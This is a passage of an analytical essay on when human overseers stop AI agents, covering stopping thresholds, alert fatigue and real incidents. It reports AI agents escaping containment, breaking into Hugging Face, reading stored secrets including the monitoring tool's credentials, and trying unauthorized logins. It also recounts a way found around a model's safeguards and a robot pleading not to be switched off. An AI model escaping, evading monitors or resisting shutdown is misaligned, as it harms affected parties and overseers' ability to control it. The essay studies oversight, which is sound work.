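Early in the migration, a pause costs little because the old database is still serving customers and the agents keep a list of what they have copied. The engineer can pause them, look up the tables and let them continue 20 minutes later. Suppose this costs the shop $500 and losing the live records would cost it $5 million. By the earlier formula, the shop should want a pause if there is more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the records are in danger.

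The engineer can stop the agents first and investigate during the pause, which removes most of the case for waiting. Operators can't pause and resume a crude unit this way.

Stopping costs much more during the switch to the new database. The website is offline, some records exist only in the new database, and the agents are updating both the old and the new. If stopping now would mean two more hours offline and $100,000 in lost sales, the shop's threshold rises 200-fold, to about 2%. The stop may also be incomplete. Perez notes that stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued, and that stopping the program does not undo changes it has already made. Halting the agents halfway through an update might leave the two databases mismatched, so a careful engineer could reasonably want to wait until the end of a batch.

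A stop can cost even more when many customers share a system. Suppose the engineer works for the company that runs the model, and the only control halts it for all 10,000 customers. If each customer loses $500, a needless stop costs $5 million, the same as the accident, so the threshold for stopping rises to 50%. An engineer who refused to stop the model at a 10% chance of danger would be weighing the costs correctly. A control that halted only the shop's agents would bring the threshold back to 0.01%, so the design of the control may matter much more than the overseer's courage.

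### Who would pay for it

The premise that the person who stops the system bears the consequences is the hardest to check. Colleagues would probably not notice a 20-minute pause in the middle of the night. They would certainly notice one at the switch-over, because the website would stay offline, and the engineer would have to explain why. Some employers may take responsibility for the stop themselves, as the president of the New York Stock Exchange did in 2015, but that is a single case.

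Responsibility may also be unclear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen if the shop gave both the on-call engineer and the project manager the authority to stop the migration. Each could assume the other was watching or would want to be consulted.

An overseer who expects to be a scapegoat has a reason to stop an AI agent too early, the opposite of what the analogy predicts. Perez cites legal scholars who call such a person a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for a machine without having much control over it. An engineer who is sure to be blamed for lost records has more to lose by not stopping the agent, and so would stop it on weaker evidence of a problem. Whether this outweighs the pressure to keep the agent running depends on whether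 the employer punishes outages or accidents more harshly.

The engineer is also in no physical danger, and may be at home with a laptop. If the earlier explanation is right, overseers of agents are likely to hesitate longer than people near a hazard, though the pipeline cases could not confirm that.

The company itself may want to stop the agents too late, even if its engineer is brave. Suppose the shop's contracts limit what it owes customers for lost records to $200,000. Its own threshold for stopping at the switch-over is then a 33% chance of disaster, but counting the customers' losses would lower it to 2%. An engineer acting in the company's interest would therefore keep the agents running at a 20% chance of disaster. Promising the engineer freedom from blame would not fix this, because the conflict is between the company and its customers.

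### How good are the warnings?

Even trained people disagree about when an agent needs interrupting. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same written guide to mark where somebody should have stepped in during a coding agent's 56 actions. Their agreement was 0.047, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. AI models also did poorly. One small model never called for an intervention, and larger ones matched the human marks only moderately well, and only when they could read the whole record of the agent's work.

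This is good evidence that the right moment is often unclear, but it comes from three people judging a debugging task. They marked places where the agent should pause, ask a question or think again, and missing one would not have caused serious harm. People might agree more readily that somebody should interrupt an agent deleting unfamiliar tables.

False alerts may be a bigger problem with AI agents than in any refinery. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large organisation where only about 0.01% of daily security alerts were linked to a real attack. If alerts about agents were that unreliable, even the $500 pause would only just pay for itself. At the switch-over, stopping for every alert would cost the shop 200 times what it saved. An engineer would be right to ignore such an alert, and it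 would be unfair to call that reluctance.

Companies can filter alerts, but many may still get through. According to *AlertGuardian* (2026), engineers on a large gaming platform received about 300,000 alerts a day until new software cut the number to 15,000, or about ten a minute. That is still roughly twice the rate at the Toledo refinery in the 12 hours before its fire. The software also classifies each minute by whether an engineer needs to do anything, with 98% accuracy, which would still mean about 29 errors a day. These alerts concerned servers and games rather than agents, but the engineer in the example would probably receive agent alerts through a similar system.

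Experience could make overseers slower to react to an odd signal. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people watched a robot and decided when to take over. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators, who waited until the robot was closer to failure. The novices reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as the robot stalling near a wall. The experienced operators may have been right to wait, since a robot that hesitates often recovers on its own. But an engineer overseeing an AI agent would presumably also wait longer after seeing many strangely named tables turn out to be temporary copies, even though the next one might hold customer records.

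### What the logs can settle

The premise that nobody sees the prevented harm is weaker for AI agents than for a chemical plant. The engineer can open the log, read the exact command and check which tables the agent was deleting. If those tables held live records, everybody can see that the stop was justified, perhaps within minutes. The engineer faces little penalty for a justified stop because colleagues can tell it from a false one.

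The engineers may even be able to find out what would have happened if they had not stopped the agents. They could restore a copy of the database as it was at the time of the stop and let the agents continue on the copy. Refinery operators cannot rerun an upset this way. But agents do not always take the same steps twice, so a harmless second run would not prove that the first would have ended well.

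Logs help less when the danger builds up gradually. Perez describes agents that drift from their task through small, apparently sensible steps, and cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95% of violations, with almost four steps' warning on average. An engineer who acts on that warning stops the agents before they have done anything wrong, so the log contains only harmless commands, and an earlier stop leaves less evidence that it was necessary.

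Logs can also expose an engineer who did not stop an agent. After an accident, a reviewer may see that the engineer opened the alert at 2:14 am and dismissed it 20 seconds later. Such a record could make engineers much more likely to be blamed for failing to stop an agent, which would push them towards stopping it. But if the same log shows that every engineer dismissed thousands of similar alerts, the reviewer may conclude that the alert was useless and excuse them all.

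### Late stops without any reluctance

Overseers of AI agents could stop them too late even if the analogy is wrong about why. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires. People who approve one routine request after another stop looking closely at them. Experienced developers may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests. These overseers would stop the agent late because they had not noticed the danger, like the staff at La Porte who had become used to gas alarms.

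Sometimes overseers get no alert. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent from Lovable, a company whose software builds applications for its users. The agent wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went out with the fault, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. In that account, nothing in the process caught the mistake, so the failure did not come from an overseer's hesitation. In the migration, an agent that swapped two columns in every record could do similar damage without any alert appearing on the engineer's screen.

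In other cases, the overseer sees the problem but has no time to act. The same work describes incidents in which the chance to intervene passed before anyone could use it. If the shop's agent deletes 1,000 records a second and the engineer takes two minutes to read the alert and respond, 120,000 records are lost. If it deletes a whole table with one command, the harm is complete before the alert appears, so the engineer's fear of blame makes no difference to the outcome.

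A company can give the decision back to a person by making the agent ask before it does anything drastic. A refinery keeps running while its operator hesitates, but an agent waiting for approval does nothing until somebody answers. An engineer who holds up a migration by leaving a request unanswered may also get a call from the project manager. Pressure to keep the work moving would therefore lead people to approve requests too readily.

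Requiring approval for every action can make the agents less safe. If each of the twenty agents asks for approval five times an hour, the engineer has to make a decision every 36 seconds. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first system refers only the actions that look worst, which include 60% of the dangerous ones, and that a fresh reviewer catches 95% of those. It stops 57% of the dangerous actions. The second system refers every dangerous action, but its tired reviewer catches only 30% of them.

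The researchers found the same pattern in their model, where safety was greatest when only some actions were referred for review. They used real data on agents' actions but did not test human reviewers, so the best number of requests to send an actual engineer is still unknown.

The shop could also make deletions reversible. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before some actions become permanent. If the shop kept deleted tables for 24 hours, the engineer could stop the agents several minutes late and still recover every record.

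## What has happened when AI systems needed stopping?

The online shop and its engineer are invented, but people have now had to decide whether to interrupt many real AI systems. The evidence ranges from half a million interruptions of a coding agent, most of which involved almost no loss, to a few company decisions that involved large losses. Nobody collected this evidence to study overseers' reluctance, so each piece has to be checked to see whether it could reveal any.

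### Interrupting a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. In the paper, a turn starts when a user gives an instruction and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. People who had used the agent for around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

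By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

The change of setting could by itself produce the higher interruption rate. Suppose everybody interrupted 1% of turns when approving each step and 21% when not, and that all sessions were equally long. Raising the share of sessions without approval from 20% to 40% would then raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%. A gap as wide as 1% to 21% seems unlikely, so people's habits probably changed too. The experienced group may also differ from the beginners because some beginners give up.

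The common reasons for interrupting were mundane. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others already had the help they needed, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic does not list fear of damage as a common reason. (Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the underlying conversations.)

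This is a weak test of reluctance to stop an agent, because interrupting takes a few seconds, nobody else has to know, and the user can tell the agent to carry on. The stopping threshold is therefore close to zero, and we would expect people to interrupt freely, as the water utility's repair crews did when handing over a job was easy. The figures also don't show how many turns users should have interrupted. A rate of 9% would be excellent if 10% of turns needed interrupting, but poor if 40% did.

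A falling intervention rate is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, but the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so they may have had less to correct.

### Two models withdrawn by order

Stopping a model for every customer is far more expensive. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to Perez, it was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, except that filters sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

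On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that it had found a way around the safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An official said the administration spent hours the next day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said instead that the government called at 1 pm, allowed 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat.

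The written order arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 pm, about a day after Amazon's call.

The government therefore made the decision, and Anthropic and its customers bore the consequences. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model. It restored access in stages after training a new filter against the method Amazon had found. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that global access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal.

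It is hard to say whether Anthropic was right not to stop or was just reluctant to. The company said the method had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and read Amazon's findings at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself. Anthropic had a motive to judge the danger small because it would lose so much by stopping, though its judgment may still have been right.

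The officials were in the opposite position. If an official expects 1 unit of blame for a needless stop and 20 for a disaster, the threshold for stopping is about 5% under the earlier formula, and lower still if somebody else takes the blame for the outage. Giving the decision to someone who doesn't bear the losses from a stop can overcome reluctance, but it can also lead to stops that do more harm than good. Nobody can tell whether this stop was worthwhile, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable had stayed available for those 19 days.

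### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing agents in July 2026 when they escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) records when its staff noticed trouble and how they responded.

| Date (times in UTC) | What staff noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
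| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | Leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board in early July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
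| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken control of a shared software server | They took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 pm | The monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests at 5:37 pm |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking their agents to Hugging Face | They blocked the test from running at all |

The agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, so OpenAI's stops all came too late to prevent the break-in. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, without knowing where it came from. It had little reason to hesitate, because it was the one being harmed and it gave up nothing it wanted by cutting off the intruder. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected.

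Of the recorded AI cases, the decision on 27 June most closely resembles an operator seeing a warning, considering a stop and carrying on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents it as one of several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but does not give the on-call staff's reasons.

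The on-call staff may well have thought the alert was harmless. A cybersecurity test is meant to make agents look for weaknesses, so tracing the activity to a test seemed to explain it. Enbridge's staff similarly explained their leak alarms by attributing them to a bubble of vapour. The on-call staff may also have wanted to avoid spoiling an expensive test, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence of that.

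Stopping that one test might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that reached Hugging Face were in later tests and used a different flaw. The stop would have helped if it had led someone to keep the tests off until they understood what the agents were doing. On 5 July staff took the server offline, but they fixed the faults they had found and resumed the tests two days later. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. Like the pipeline controllers, the staff were willing to interrupt the process but restarted it before they had correctly diagnosed the problem.

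The response on 19 July took five hours and 34 minutes. In that time agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Waiting for information is more dangerous when the system, unlike a leaking pipe, can gain access to the instruments its overseers rely on.

OpenAI has since promised to define which kinds of behaviour require escalation and to "clarify decision rights" over pausing or ending an activity. That suggests it was not always clear who could order a stop, which would delay even someone who didn't fear blame.

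### OpenAI's pauses and a shutdown that failed

After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped the test and, on 25 July, ended all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. This was four weeks after the on-call staff had let the earlier test continue. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. The announcement does not name the individuals who made these decisions.

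It also doesn't quantify their cost, though it says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored.

OpenAI's image also suffered. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Axios reporters who described OpenAI's announcement as a decision to "blink first". The phrase implies that stopping is a loss of nerve, much as a newspaper had portrayed the New York Stock Exchange's halt in 2015.

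OpenAI paused anyway, but by then its failure to stop was public and there was no longer any doubt that its agents could do harm. Con Edison's quick response in September 1977 is similar evidence. People are more willing to stop when they have just had a disaster, so we can infer little from these cases about how they would treat an ambiguous first warning.

The August announcement included a more useful change. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, and the deadline keeps short delays from adding up to a long one. However, paging three teams could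 leave each waiting for another to act.

The rule was about a month old when another model escaped. On 20 September an internal research model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot while working on a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

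If the 30-minute rule covered this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. TechSpot does not explain why. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic system had worked, a belief the Energy Institute warns plant managers about. If so, they trusted a machine too much, and promising that nobody would be blamed for a needless stop would not have helped.

OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume after validating its fixes and testing further. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start again. These decisions were cautious, but they could make the next overseer's job harder. An overseer has more to lose by confirming an escape if they know that doing so may halt work on the company's most capable models.

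OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping its research models. *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output "within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene". That figure leaves out the time people spend reading an alert, consulting and deciding. In September, the system would have helped greatly if staff had spent those two and a half hours looking for a way to stop the run, but hardly at all if they had not yet decided to stop it. The system is also designed to halt models if it breaks down itself, so OpenAI accepted some needless stops to avoid missing a necessary one.

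OpenAI has caught at least one problem earlier. An internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture behaved in unwanted ways during limited use by staff. OpenAI paused access, added tests and safeguards, and then restored it, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. In one case the model tried to log in to colleagues' machines without good reason. In another it issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on its machine, but the command timed out.

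OpenAI says its first added safeguards were deliberately conservative and that it then tuned them to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. The tuning may be sensible, since people ignore a monitor that interrupts them constantly. But Uber's engineers made the same trade-off, and staff will notice the drop in needless interruptions long before they notice a danger the monitor has missed.

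### Counting the stops that did not happen

These cases come from two companies that wrote much of the record themselves. Perez studied a wider set of cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He started with 1,400 incidents and removed 187 in which AI was incidental. He found that nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80%.

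Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each classified every incident separately. Perez set rules in advance for resolving disagreements and decided the hard cases himself. In about 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been possible in only about 60%. Perez also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the classification of five.

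The 80% figure makes the record look worse than it is. Like accident reports, the catalogue leaves out many successes that drew little attention. Under Perez's rules, a company that withdrew its system after the harm was complete also counts as not having stopped it. In one 2016 case, a security robot bumped into a small child at a shopping mall and resumed its patrol once the way was clear. The mall docked its robots within days, but this does not count as a stop.

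Perez asked what was missing in each incident where the system was not stopped. In 632 cases, nobody had put a usable stop in place, usually because no one had the legal or institutional authority to require one and less often because the technology did not exist. In the other 340, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. His published totals can also be broken down by how independently the system acted.

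| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | No usable stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that only returns an output | 883 | 155 | 190 | 538 |
| System that assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 59 |
| Agentic system | 120 | 38 | 47 | 35 |

Among incidents where the system was not stopped, someone had a way to stop it in 26% of those involving simple tools and 57% of those involving agentic systems. Perez emphasises that a way to stop the system is usually missing. That is true of the whole collection, but in most of the incidents where an agentic system was not stopped, someone had a way to stop it and did not use it. The numbers are small, and he warns that the labels for autonomy are the least reliable. His definition of "agentic" also includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots, so many of the 47 people or organisations concerned were probably not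 watching a software agent.

These counts can't show whether anyone was unwilling to stop a system. The category of unused stops would include a driver who wasn't looking, an engineer who disbelieved an alert, and a manager who saw the danger but feared the cost of stopping. News reports seldom give the reason, and the classification doesn't record it. Unwillingness could explain at most the 340 cases in which a stop was available but not used, and possibly very few of them. The 241 stops that did happen could include late ones, so unwillingness might have delayed some of those too.

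### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The closest older parallel to a runaway agent is probably the trading program that ruined Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new software on seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers but missed the last. When the market opened, an obsolete function on that server began sending orders without accounting for those already filled.

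In about 45 minutes, the program made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. At that rate, even a few minutes spent deciding whether to stop the program cost more than most needless halts would have.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error and named the obsolete function. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Once trading went wrong, the technology team looked for the fault while the system was still running. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the obsolete function on those servers too.

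The regulator blamed weak controls and the lack of procedures to guide staff through a serious malfunction. It did not describe anyone who wanted to halt trading but was afraid to do so. Knight's losses are strong evidence for stopping a fast system before diagnosing the fault, but confusion explains them at least as well as reluctance does.

### Blame and sympathy in experiments

In 2021 the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment on blame in which 2,000 American adults each judged a doctor in an invented malpractice case. In each version, an AI system recommended either standard or unusual treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm.

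When the system recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended something unusual, they did not similarly favour the doctor for rejecting it. So people can be blamed for overruling a machine, at least when it recommends the normal course.

An overseer who interrupts an agent doing apparently routine work might expect the same. But a doctor who rejected standard care also gave unusual care, so participants may have objected to the treatment more than to the overruling. The patient was also harmed in every version, so the experiment did not measure how people judge a decision that only wastes time, as a needless stop often does.

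People may also hesitate to switch a machine off because it asks them not to, which never happens to refinery operators. Aike Horstmann and colleagues tested this in Germany in 2018 with 85 volunteers and a small humanoid robot. After each volunteer had done some tasks with the robot, the experimenters told the volunteer they could switch it off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them to leave it on. Thirteen of those did, and the other 30 took about twice as long to switch it off as people who had heard no objection.

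An earlier experiment, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2007, supports the same conclusion. People hesitated about three times as long before switching off a robot that had seemed clever and agreeable as they did with one that had seemed neither.

The volunteers may have delayed out of sympathy, surprise or politeness rather than fear of a reprimand. They also had no reason to hurry, because leaving the robot on endangered nobody and the experimenters had made switching it off optional. An engineer who believed that an agent was deleting customer records would have a strong reason to ignore its objections, but neither experiment gave volunteers a comparable reason.
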